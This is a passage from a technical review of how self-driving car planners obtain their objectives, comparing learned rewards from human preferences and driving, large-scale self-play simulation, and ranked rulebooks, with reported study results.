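Much of this research shares one simple simulator with a three-lane road seen from above. A human-driven car moves from the right lane into the middle one, and the person chooses how the robot car should behave. Katz and colleagues used four features:

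- **Lane position:** a function of the squared distance to the nearest lane centre, with lane centres 0.17 units apart.
- **Speed:** −(v − 1)², where 1 is the full speed.
- **Heading:** sin θ, where θ is 90 degrees when the car points along the road.
- **Collision:** −exp(−(7dx² + 3dy²)), where dx and dy are the sideways and lengthwise distances between the two cars.

Some versions add distance from the road edge. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses five features, including a penalty for driving close to the edge. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) uses seven, including distance from the road edge, a preference for the right lane and a penalty for reversing.

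The heading feature works like the cosine term in the hand-written objectives, with the sign reversed because this is a reward.

The collision feature is very broad. If a lane is 3.5 m wide, one unit is about 20 m. The penalty for having a car directly alongside in the next lane is 82 per cent of the penalty for two cars being in exactly the same place, and for a car 10 m ahead in the same lane it is about 49 per cent. Learning can change the feature's weight but not its shape, so anyone who is happy to drive alongside other cars will seem to care little about collisions.

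In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), ten people each answered 150 questions about driving with four similar features. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving when the software controlled only the steering, at a fixed speed. Two of the ten weighted collision avoidance somewhat differently from the rest, which may mean they preferred a more aggressive style.

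Seventy questions is a lot to ask of a car buyer, so Basu and colleagues tried to learn more from each one by also asking which feature mattered most to the choice. In simulations and a laboratory study, the extra question helped the software learn people's preferences faster. In a small pilot, people's choices between trajectories also became more consistent. When two trajectories differ in reward by one unit, the fitted model predicts that people will choose the better one 83 per cent of the time without the extra question and 99.6 per cent with it. This may be partly because the software picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which made them easier to compare.

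Basu and colleagues also cite their earlier study, in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive as they did but actually preferred a more defensive one. If that holds generally, a planner that perfectly learned a person's objective from their own driving would still not drive the way they prefer as a passenger. Asking people to choose between trajectories avoids this problem because they judge the car as passengers.

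### What four features leave out

Sadigh and colleagues ended up with similar reward functions for everyone in their user study. The resulting driving was safe, but Katz and colleagues describe the best trajectories for different people as almost indistinguishable. People may want much the same thing, or the features may have been too crude to show how they differ.

Katz and colleagues added a feature that the software learned from each person's answers. A small neural network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, took in the robot car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other car. It produced a single number, which became a fifth feature in the weighted sum, alongside the four hand-written ones. The software trained the network and adjusted the weights together so that the sum predicted the person's choices.

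Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen for them and then 75 standard test questions. For 14 of the 15, the extra feature improved predictions on the test questions by 2 to 21 per cent. The exception was the driver whose answers the four original features already predicted best. The best trajectories now differed from person to person, which suggests that the original features had missed real differences between drivers.

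The learned feature is harder to read than a formula, so the researchers had to plot it piece by piece to find out what it did. For one driver, it peaked sharply when the car pointed straight ahead and dropped near the other car. Its value was the same whether the driver was in front of the other car or behind it, because the network received only the distance between them. When the researchers added an input that distinguished front from behind, the plot showed that this driver preferred to be in front.

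The trajectories stayed on the road and avoided collisions for 14 drivers, but not for the one whose extra feature had failed to improve the predictions. The software can learn only from the drivers' answers, including careless ones. Another driver had often chosen trajectories that went backwards, and with the four original features, the best trajectory for that person began by reversing.

### Networks that learn the whole cost

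A neural network can also learn the entire cost from sensor data, with no hand-written features. Early versions, such as Neural Motion Planner (2019) and ST-P3 (2022), estimated a cost for every cell of a grid around the car and chose a low-cost path through it. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues argue that this wastes most of the training on places the car could not reach in the next few seconds. These grid-based planners usually matched human driving less closely than networks that predict the human's path directly.

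Their own planner, published in October 2026, estimates costs only for trajectories the car could drive. It generates 512 of them in 16 groups, each representing a different intention. The network gives each trajectory a cost from 0 to 100 at every time step, for each of six possible futures of the surrounding traffic. For the first second, the planner uses the cost in the worst of the six futures. After that, it averages the six costs, weighted by the probability of each future. It then blends the trajectories within each group, giving more weight to those with lower costs, and picks the group with the lowest cost.

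The training works by ranking. For each sampled trajectory, the penalty is

max(0, human's cost − trajectory's cost + margin)

so the penalty disappears once the trajectory costs more than the human's by at least the margin. The margin grows with distance from the human's path and rises sharply if the trajectory hits something or leaves the road. A path 20 cm from the human's that clips a cyclist therefore has to cost far more than one 20 cm away on the other side that doesn't.

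Abouelazm and colleagues tested what each part of the margin contributes, first on nuScenes and then on 2.6 hours of driving in Germany that the network had not trained on:

| What sets the margin | Collision rate, nuScenes | Collision rate, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path only | 0.20% | 1.71% |
| Collisions and leaving the road only | 0.11% | 1.48% |
| All of these | 0.07% | 0.68% |

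Human driving alone gave the worst result. The information about collisions came from a rule that the researchers wrote, and the planner needed both.

On nuScenes, ST-P3 had a collision rate of 0.71 per cent, ten times the new planner's. But the larger version of SparseDrive, the best of the planners that predict the path directly, had a rate of 0.06 per cent and also stayed closer to the human's path. The new planner did better on the unfamiliar German roads, where the smaller version of SparseDrive had a rate of 2.73 per cent and Alpamayo 1.5, a model more than a hundred times larger, had 0.87 per cent. The tests were open-loop, meaning the researchers compared each three-second plan with what had happened on the road, and the plans never affected what the car met next.

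The learned cost was less reliable than the collision rates suggest. Given a random pair of trajectories, one safe and one unsafe, it assigned the higher cost to the unsafe one 86 per cent of the time on nuScenes but only 63 per cent in Germany, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Engineers can also correct the cost while the car is driving. If a traffic light transmits a red signal to the car, the planner can raise the cost of any trajectory through the junction to 100 without retraining. In one example from Germany, all of SparseDrive's candidates ran the red light, so re-scoring them could not have helped. The new planner's candidates were varied enough to include one that stopped.

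### Learned objectives on the road

The best road evidence comes from Motional's *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which combines a hand-written objective with a learned one. A search procedure tries sequences of acceleration and braking over the next eight seconds and keeps the 100 most promising. A neural network then picks the one most like human driving. The researchers trained this network with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on 1,360 hours of expert driving. In each recorded situation, it learned to give the highest score to the candidate closest to what the human did. Training excluded candidates that would have hit another road user.

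The search minimizes its own objective, with weights of 10 each for collisions and clearance, 0.2 for acceleration, 0.1 each for missing the speed limit and for stopping at the right distance, and 0.05 for jerk. The objective squares jerk and acceleration, and its collision term is the squared difference in speed between the car and the vehicle it hits.

This part has the usual problems of hand-written costs. As published, the clearance penalty applies only while there is a gap. With the 2 m buffer used in testing, a car 10 cm behind another gets a penalty of 36, but if it bumps into that car at 0.3 m/s, it gets a collision penalty of 0.9.

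Tomov and colleagues drove four planners on public roads in Las Vegas, each with a safety driver:

| Planner | Candidates | Choice among them | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | fixed set | learned | 64 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | fixed set with a safety filter | learned | 88 | 6.8 |
| Search alone | search | hand-written | 116 | 7.7 |
| TreeIRL | search | learned | 268 | 17.9 |

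The learned objective did badly when nothing else kept the car safe. When it was used to pick from reasonable candidates already found by the search, it more than doubled the distance between takeovers. TreeIRL had no takeovers for failing to follow the car in front or for another car cutting in, but it had one for traffic lights about every 67 miles.

A takeover reflects the safety driver's judgement, and when Tomov and colleagues re-ran the situations in simulation, many would not have ended in a collision. Their data also contain exceptions to their claim that TreeIRL won on every measure on the road. DriveIRL went 64 miles between instances of mildly uncomfortable braking, as measured from the car's motion, and TreeIRL went 16. In the more realistic of their two simulators, TreeIRL spent an average of 5 seconds of each 30-second run above the speed limit, more than any other planner.

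The bigger limitation is that TreeIRL controls only speed. It assumes the car is on the lane's centre line and leaves sideways correction to later software. The Las Vegas results therefore support learning how people brake and follow other cars, but they don't show whether a car can learn how people trade lane position against clearance.

Kim, Park and Han (November 2026) studied lane position in *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers*, although only in a simulator with a real steering wheel. They recorded two people driving through left-hand curves at 30 to 70 km/h and inferred where in the lane each person preferred to be and how far ahead each looked when steering. Both are settings of a steering controller, not weights in an objective, but they are inferred in much the same way.

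Neither driver kept to the lane centre. The first moved towards the inside of the curve by 7 cm in the gentlest bend and 34 cm in the tightest, so an objective penalizing squared offset would have treated this person's normal driving as an error. At 70 km/h, one driver steered towards a point about 21 m ahead and the other about 10 m ahead.

Kim and colleagues then let the software steer through three curves it had not learned from. In all three, the personalized version stayed closer to each driver's path than a standard version did. For the second driver, the typical difference from the driver's path was about 10 cm with the personalized version, compared with 16 to 19 cm with the standard one. For the first driver, the difference hardly changed in one curve (13.0 cm instead of 13.6 cm).

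### Many objectives fit the same driving

The main objection to learning from drivers is that their behaviour doesn't determine their objective. If the only assumption is that drivers behave optimally, an objective that gives every trajectory a score of zero explains all driving perfectly. Multiplying all the weights by ten also leaves the best trajectory unchanged. The maximum-entropy form removes these two problems, but not others, because it also has to predict how often drivers choose each option.

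In the van example, k came out at 6.5 because the weight on squared offset was fixed at 1. If both weights are free, many pairs predict that exactly 90 of 100 drivers will cross the line. Three of them give very different predictions for a second van, which sticks only 20 cm into the lane. A driver can pass it from the lane centre with a gap of 0.55 m, or move over by 0.45 m and leave a full metre:

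| Weight on squared offset | Weight on closeness | Cross the line at the first van | Move over at the second van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 90% | 67% |
| 1 | 6.5 | 90% | 75% |
| 5 | 18.0 | 90% | 93% |

Drivers with the weights in the first row don't care about lane position at all, but data from the first van doesn't show this. Adding data from the second van would reveal it, so the ambiguity shrinks as the recorded situations become more varied.

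Kim and colleagues had the same problem when they fitted a formula for lane position to recordings of real drivers. The formula has a constant part and a part that depends on the curve, and many combinations of the two fit the recordings equally well. The recordings determined the position much better than either part, at least for curves like the recorded ones. On a much sharper curve, those combinations would predict different positions.

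Recording more ordinary driving does little to show how large the collision weight is. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions a driver could have chosen a trajectory that ended in a crash but was otherwise just as good, and never did. The maximum-entropy model gives this record a probability of 96 per cent with a collision weight of 10, and practically 100 per cent with a weight of 20. The two weights are therefore hard to tell apart from the recordings, but the first implies a crash on one occasion in 22,000 and the second on one in 485 million. Demonstrations of careful driving show that the weight is large, but they determine it less precisely than any other term, even though it matters most for safety.

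One argument for learning, from Abbeel and Ng, is that the car doesn't need to recover the driver's exact weights. If it matches the driver's average feature values, it does as well as the driver under any of the candidate objectives. This holds when the traffic resembles the recordings and the features include everything the driver cares about. Matching those averages is little evidence of how the car will drive in situations that were never recorded.

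Another approach is to keep many plausible controller settings instead of picking one. Kim and colleagues drew a large sample of settings that fitted each driver's recordings. For the first driver, 79 per cent of them brought the car within 25 cm of the lane boundary in at least one of the 16 recorded conditions. The researchers then penalised such settings, which reduced the share to 29 per cent. The final controller, an average over the sample, stayed more than 25 cm from the boundary in every condition, and its fit to the recordings barely changed. The added clearance was largest where the recordings had left the most uncertainty. However, someone still had to choose the 25 cm threshold and the strength of the penalty.

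Preference learning can fill the gap more directly, because people can compare simulated near-crashes that nobody would want to demonstrate. But they are watching coloured cars on a screen and are in no danger. Their answers may show which of two close passes they dislike more, but can hardly show how many minutes of delay they would accept to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a death.

Most developers who learn the objective from human driving handle collisions separately. Abouelazm and colleagues accounted for them in the training margin, and Tomov and colleagues did so in the search. In TreeIRL, human driving influences how gently the car brakes, but engineers chose the collision weight of 10.

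## The case for a simple reward and very large amounts of simulated driving

Careful drivers almost never crash, so it is hard to learn from recordings of them how heavily a planner should weigh a collision. Some researchers argue that if a car can crash millions of times in simulation, its objective needs only a few simple terms, such as a reward for reaching the destination and a penalty for hitting something. For example, engineers who write a cost function by hand add a following-distance term to prevent tailgating, but the collision penalty alone should suffice for a car that learns from its own crashes, because tailgating causes enough crashes for it to learn to keep its distance.

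The usual training method is self-play, in which copies of the planner control all the moving vehicles in the simulation. The surrounding traffic improves as the planner does, and difficult situations arise without anyone scripting them. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used this method for 1.6 billion km of driving in Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple.

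### How Gigaflow works

Gigaflow's planner is a neural network, called a policy, that chooses actions without comparing candidate trajectories. It takes in the car's own motion, the nearby road edges and vehicles, and the route, then picks one of 12 combinations of forward and sideways jerk. During training, a second network estimates how much reward the car can expect from its current situation. When an action turns out better than that estimate, the software makes the policy more likely to choose it again.

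A single policy controls every simulated road user, from pedestrians to lorries. At the start of each episode, the software gives each road user a random size, destination and set of reward weights. The policy receives that road user's weights as an input, but not the weights or destinations of the others. It therefore learns many driving styles, and has to cope with others whose intentions it doesn't know. After training, engineers can make the car more cautious by changing the input weights, without retraining the policy. They still have to choose the weights, but they can see how the car drives with each set before deciding.

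The training traffic also includes bad drivers. Up to 5 per cent of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments. The software leaves their driving out of the training data, so the policy learns to avoid them but not imitate them.

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on one computer with eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each world. The training run covered 9,500 years of driving in under ten days. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the whole run comes to less than $8,000. The policy learns almost nothing from most of the driving because it is routine, so the software discards about 80 per cent of the simulated experience.

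The reward contains no term for merging, but the policy learned to merge. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway. After about 3 million km of training, cars in the farthest lane sometimes failed to get through, but after 90 million km, every car got through.

### Benchmark results and the remaining collisions

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmark platforms without training it on any of them. Two of the platforms were CARLA, a simulator with hand-designed routes, and Waymax, which replays scenes that Waymo's cars recorded.

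| Benchmark | Measure | Gigaflow | Best earlier planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | score | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 | driving score | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA LAV | driving score | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA Longest6 | driving score | 92 | 83 |
| Waymax | scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |

These were the best results in early 2025. Mosaic has since overtaken Gigaflow on nuPlan.

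The researchers also watched recordings of the collisions. In nuPlan, there were 15 in 1,118 scenarios, and they blamed the policy for none. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a vehicle appearing inside the car. In four, a simulated pedestrian who could not react walked into the car, and in two, another road user ran a red light. In Waymax, they judged only five of 187 collisions to be both the policy's fault and avoidable. In most of the others, a rule-based car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision.

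This analysis is plausible, and the team published the videos, but they were judging their own planner. Under NuPlan's automatic rule, more fault fell on the policy than in the team's analysis. The policy scored 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, where 100 means it had none.

### The reward terms

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach at the University of Tartu. They trained on a map of their own city in Estonia, where they hope to deploy the planner. Their reward is the sum of eight terms. C is a coefficient that the software draws separately for each term and each vehicle, and a time step lasts 0.1 seconds:

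| Term | Reward | Range of C |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | +0.25 for coming within 1 to 3 m of it | fixed |
| Hitting a vehicle | −C × (1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road edge | −C × (1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Red light | −C for crossing the line | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | −C per step with acceleration above 3 m/s² | 0 to 0.01 |
| Lane centre | C × (0.05 × exp(0.5 − x) − x) per step, if α is below 60° | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
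| Heading | C × (min(cos α, 0) + 0.0025 × (1 − α/90°)) per step | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moving | 0.00025 × max(cos α, 0) per step at 2.5 m/s or more | fixed |

Here v is the car's speed in m/s, α is its heading error, and x is its distance in metres from its preferred line, which can be up to 30 cm to either side of the lane centre.

The collision and road-edge penalties double at 10 m/s and triple at 20 m/s, so braking still reduces the penalty when a car can no longer avoid a crash. With C at 1, a collision at 10 m/s cancels the reward for eight waypoints, the most that any route has. When C is 0.5 or more, a collision also ends the drive, and the car loses any reward it would have earned afterwards. With C at 0.05, a car loses only 0.1 in the same collision, less than the reward for one waypoint.

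Gigaflow's collision penalty is C + 0.1v, so even its most reckless drivers, with C at zero, are penalized for crashing while moving. The Tartu version has no collision penalty for such drivers.

The lane-centre term is positive only within about 8 cm of the preferred line, and beyond that it falls almost in proportion to distance. The 60-degree limit switches the term off when the car is turning across the road or facing the wrong way, so it doesn't penalise a car for being off centre while turning round or reward one for being centred while driving against traffic.

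The heading term penalizes driving the wrong way about 400 times as much as it rewards perfect alignment, which earns 0.0025 × C per step. At the highest coefficient, a perfectly aligned car needs 400 seconds to earn the value of one waypoint, which a wrong-way driver loses every second. If alignment earned more, a car could profit from standing still and pointing straight ahead. The term hardly changes between 0 and 90 degrees, so it doesn't discourage lane changes or turns. The reward for moving is the same at any speed above 2.5 m/s, so it doesn't encourage speeding.

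None of these terms measures clearance or time to collision, but the policy can still learn to leave a gap when it passes the parked van. Suppose passing takes three seconds and the lane-centre coefficient is at its maximum. Squeezing past in the lane loses 0.042 and crossing the centre line loses 0.107, while waiting behind the van earns no more waypoints. With the collision coefficient at 1, scraping the van at 5 m/s loses 1.5. Crossing the line loses 0.065 more than squeezing past, so crossing is better if it reduces the chance of contact by more than about 4.3 percentage points. Counting the future reward that a crash would cut off lowers this threshold. The engineers don't have to choose a curve for clearance, because the policy learns from experience how risky a 15 cm gap is, but its estimate is only as accurate as the simulator's model of steering errors and other drivers.

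### How simple the reward really is

Gigaflow's reward has nine terms, and Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, object that its designers had to tune each one individually. Several of the terms use reward shaping, which means they reward behaviour that should help the car, such as alignment with the lane, rather than an outcome.

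Making this simple reward work took considerable engineering, some of it outside the formula. Training discounts later rewards by 0.1 per cent for every 0.3-second step, so waiting ten seconds at a red light lowers their value by about 3 per cent and waiting two minutes lowers it by 33 per cent. If red lights were long, the policy could get more reward by running them than by waiting. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training, and report that the policy still waited at longer red lights in the benchmarks.

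### What the Tartu team found

The Tartu policies drove much worse than Gigaflow's. The Tartu network that was better at avoiding collisions, of the two, scored 29, 17 and 23 on the three CARLA benchmarks, while Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92. In Waymax, the same Tartu network collided in 2.20 per cent of scenes, five times Gigaflow's rate.

The low scores in CARLA came mostly from wrong turns, getting stuck, running stop signs, and running red lights, the last partly because of a loophole in the red-light penalty. Rates of collision with other vehicles were broadly similar to those in Gigaflow. The reward had no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because the map does not distinguish them from yield signs. In 62 per cent of the stop-sign violations the team reviewed, the car had no one to give way to, and in 14 per cent it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

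This test of the method used a network a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500, on a map unlike CARLA's. The results show that the reward terms alone are not enough, but because of these differences they don't show that the approach fails at full scale.

Sisask and colleagues also checked how the random coefficients affected driving during the last tenth of training. Vehicles with a very low road-edge coefficient left the road more often, but raising the coefficient above about 0.25 made no difference. They suggest that a car gains little by hitting the road edge, so even a modest penalty deters it. If so, the remaining incidents are mostly mistakes, which a larger weight would not prevent. This supports the view that exact weights matter less here than in a hand-written sum, at least for leaving the road.

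In 49 per cent of collisions, one of the vehicles had a collision coefficient below 0.1, although only about 19 per cent of random pairs would include such a vehicle. When one driver had a low coefficient, the other driver's coefficient made little difference, so even a car that weighs collisions as heavily as possible still depends on how much the other driver cares about avoiding them.

### Driving among copies

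That dependence affects how to interpret Gigaflow's most striking result, which comes from a long test in its own simulator. Cars drove an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, before hitting something or leaving the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for drivers in the United States, and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in a San Francisco study.

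The Gigaflow count is stricter in that it includes every contact, but the conditions were much easier. Every car ran the same policy, with the collision and road-edge weights at their maximum. The researchers removed the random errors in vehicle control, used regular traffic lights, let the cars make 15 decisions a second instead of about three, and made each car treat itself as 10 cm larger on every side. The reported distance and time imply an average speed of only about 20 km/h. The test shows that the policy is extremely consistent with itself, but not how often it would crash among people.

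Copies can also develop habits that work only with each other. If two cars meet on a narrow road, both can move to their left or both can move to their right. Both habits avoid a crash and earn the same reward, but a car with one habit will hit a car with the other. *Expected Return Symmetries*, a 2025 paper on cooperation between separately trained agents, notes that self-play often produces arbitrary conventions like these.

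The Tartu team found an example when they set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. The policy drove both cars, which were timed to collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. A person on the main road would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the stop lines changed the behaviour in only one of the 63 cases, so the policy was apparently ignoring them.

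Supporters of self-play reply that Gigaflow did well in benchmarks where other software controlled the traffic, so it can drive among cars other than its own copies. However, that traffic is simple. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, found that self-play training brought little benefit on nuPlan, and attributes this to the fact that interacting more naturally with the benchmark's rule-based cars brings no advantage. Xiaomi still uses self-play for the version it deploys in the real world, because rule-based or replayed traffic doesn't respond to the car as real drivers do.

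Another reply is to test for private conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes tests of self-play policies among recorded human traffic and among policies from separate training runs. The improvements from its training method persisted in both, which is evidence that they do not depend heavily on particular partners. But the recorded drivers could not react, so the tests could not show how people would respond to the car.

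A more varied simulation may also help. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, criticize Gigaflow for training on a few synthetic maps without construction zones, crashed vehicles or jaywalkers. They added all three, and rule-based traffic, to maps of real cities. Their policy learned without human driving data and became the first fully learned planner to top both the standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, a set of rarer and more interactive situations. It also drove on the left where the map's lane directions required it, but a map doesn't specify how drivers signal that they are letting someone in.

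### Adding half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues took the most direct route and added a little human driving. Their reward is simpler than Gigaflow's, at +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a network to imitate people, then kept it fixed during self-play and added a penalty for differing from it:

training loss = self-play loss + λ × divergence from the imitator

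The divergence is large when the policy gives a low probability to actions that are likely under the imitator. The constant λ sets how closely the policy should follow human habits.

They tested each policy in 10,000 scenes that it had not trained on, first with copies controlling all the traffic and then with recorded human drivers:

| Training | Human driving used | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions among recorded people | Left the road among recorded people |
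|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play plus imitator | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play plus imitator | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play plus imitator | 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play plus imitator | 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation only | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and adding more made little further difference. The remaining collisions were also less severe. About one involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, compared with about 50 without human data.

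The human data also slowed the driving. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more, so the policy trained only by self-play rushed, finishing trips in 3.8 seconds on average. With human data, trips took 6.4 seconds, and the car kept larger gaps and yielded more at junctions.

The table also shows that cars trained with 30 minutes of human driving left the road more than twice as often as those trained without any, a failure that the collision figures don't include. If few scenes involved both a collision and leaving the road, the combined failure rate fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 per cent. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate with human data was still between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. Some of these crashes were probably unavoidable, because the recorded drivers can cut in front of the car but can't brake for it.

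Cornelisse and colleagues describe pure self-play as producing effective but "alien" conventions. Their results support that view and suggest that half an hour of recorded human driving can correct much of the problem. The approach no longer relies on a simple reward alone, but it keeps most of the practical advantage because so small a sample is easy to collect.

### From exact positions to camera images

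Gigaflow's policy receives the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly from the simulator. A real car has to estimate them from its sensors, and realistic camera images are too slow to generate for billions of training steps.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) solve this with a teacher and a student. The teacher learns by self-play from exact positions, much like Gigaflow. The student then controls every vehicle in a simulator that draws road users as plain boxes. At each point, the software copies the scene, lets the teacher drive on from there and trains the student to match the teacher's path. Finally, the researchers retrain only the part of the network that processes images, using real photographs paired with matching simple drawings.

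In HUGSIM, the simulator with realistic camera images, the student scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same type of network trained to imitate people. Its average speed in collisions was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitation-trained network. But it did worse in the most extreme scenarios, scoring 21.6 against 32.5, because it often yielded to aggressive cars and got stuck.

A teacher that knows exact positions can react to a pedestrian hidden behind a van, which a student with only cameras can't learn to do. *Pictura* (2026) avoids this mismatch by training a policy through self-play directly on simple rendered camera views. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *ARGUS* in November. They trained their policy for 5 million simulated hours on flat-coloured views of roads, vehicles and traffic lights. They then froze the driving part and trained a new image-processing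 part on 25 hours of realistic views reconstructed from recorded drives.

ARGUS scored 84.2 on AlpaSim, another simulator built from recorded drives, while the best planner trained by imitation scored 78.4 after learning from 1,800 hours of human driving. When Yin and colleagues gave the same camera training to a policy that had learned from exact positions, that policy kept 66 per cent of its original score, compared with 95 per cent for ARGUS. They have not yet tested ARGUS with the cameras of a car on the road.

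ARGUS reached its results by combining self-play with a small amount of training on recorded human traffic. Before the switch to realistic images, the policy trained by self-play alone scored 61.1 on AlpaSim. Adding scenes with recorded traffic, which increased the amount of training by less than 1 per cent, raised the score to 89.3. Yin and colleagues write that "self-play traffic is not human traffic" and give more specific reasons for the gap. The recordings include highway driving at speeds that the policy had never practised. AlpaSim's recorded cars also don't slow down when the car in front brakes, so a cautious car gets hit from behind. Part of the 28-point gain may therefore come from adapting to a flaw in the test. On HUGSIM, the same extra training lowered the score by 4.5 points.

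## The case for keeping safety out of the weighted sum

In a weighted sum, enough progress or saved time can outweigh a collision. Cornelisse and colleagues give their policy +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a crash, so a policy that completes ten more trips and crashes nine more times gets a higher total. A larger collision weight reduces the risk a planner will accept for a given benefit, but not to zero. Suppose a planner minimizes 1,000 times the probability of a collision plus the delay in seconds. It will accept an extra percentage point of collision risk to save more than ten seconds. With a weight of a million, it will accept an extra risk of one in 100,000 for the same saving.

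In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe two real cases that show why it matters which objectives a planner trades against each other. When a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car, the car swerved out of its lane and almost into oncoming traffic. A Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Most people would accept leaving the lane to avoid hitting a fallen rider, but many would reject entering the oncoming lane for comfort, no matter how uncomfortable the puddle would be to drive through.

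Some researchers therefore take safety out of the sum. They can make it a hard constraint, so that the planner discards every trajectory that breaks a safety limit, however well it does on other features, and picks the lowest-cost trajectory from the rest. But if every trajectory breaks the limit, the planner has none left to choose from, even though a car about to crash still needs one to follow. Ranked rules avoid this problem because the planner can always pick the trajectory that breaks the top rule least.

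### How a rulebook compares trajectories

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the ranked approach used in the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company. A rule assigns a violation score to an outcome, meaning the movements of the car and everyone around it. Zero means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations.

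They advise against scores that record only whether the car broke a rule. A speed-limit rule can measure the time spent above the limit, so a car that has to speed will do so briefly. A rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision will still brake.

A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial order. For any two rules, one can outrank the other, both can have the same rank, or the rulebook can leave their order open. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

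for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

The preferred trajectory may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. When the rules form a single list, the planner compares two trajectories on the top rule, moves down if they tie, and stops at the first difference. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes the weighted sum as the opposite case, in which all the rules have equal rank.

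If each rule is simply kept or broken, weights can reproduce a ranking. Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. In a strict list, breaking one rule adds a larger penalty than breaking all the lower ones together. With 19 rules, the top weight is 262,144. This method fails when violations vary in degree, because a tiny breach of the top rule can add a smaller penalty than a large breach of a lower one.

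Censi and colleagues demonstrate the method with a stationary vehicle blocking part of the lane. The top rule is that the obstacle must not block the car's path, and the bottom rule is to take the shortest path. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them. If the order of those two is left open, the rulebook rules out driving up to the obstacle and stopping, but does not rank squeezing past against crossing the lane boundary. In a planning test for the company's Renault Zoe, the car stayed in its lane and close to the obstacle when lane keeping ranked above clearance, and crossed the boundary when the order was reversed.

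Engineers can fill in such gaps without undoing earlier decisions. Censi and colleagues prove that three changes never reverse an existing strict preference: ranking two previously unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one, and adding a new rule at the bottom. A regulator could therefore fix the top of the list and let each manufacturer complete it.

Merging rules of equal rank into one sum brings weights back, though. In another test, the car had to change lanes close to a junction. One rule penalized changing lanes too near the junction, and another penalized the difference in heading between the car's path and the lane. The researchers gave the two rules equal rank and added their penalties, with a constant weight on the heading penalty, and the car's path depended on that weight.

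The order of the rules can also have unwelcome consequences. In a third test, the planner was doing 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and moved towards it. Braking was limited to 3.5 m/s², so the car needed almost 13 m to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, which gave it more room to brake and a slower impact. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed, because that collision would not be its fault.

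### How well a ranking matches people's choices

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested a rulebook against people's judgements. They showed 65 experienced drivers pairs of videos in which a simulated car handled the same situation in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. The drivers gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs from 92 situations. Experts had written the rulebook's 14 rules without seeing any of the answers. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians ranked highest, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and staying on the road. Driving on the correct side ranked above clearance from moving vehicles, and staying in lane was near the bottom.

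The rulebook gave no verdict on 118 pairs. On the rest, its verdict matched the majority's 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84.1 per cent for the typical driver. The researchers also trained several models on the answers. Logistic regression, which here is a weighted sum of the 14 violation scores, reached 79.1 per cent, and a random forest, which is harder to interpret, reached 82.3 per cent.

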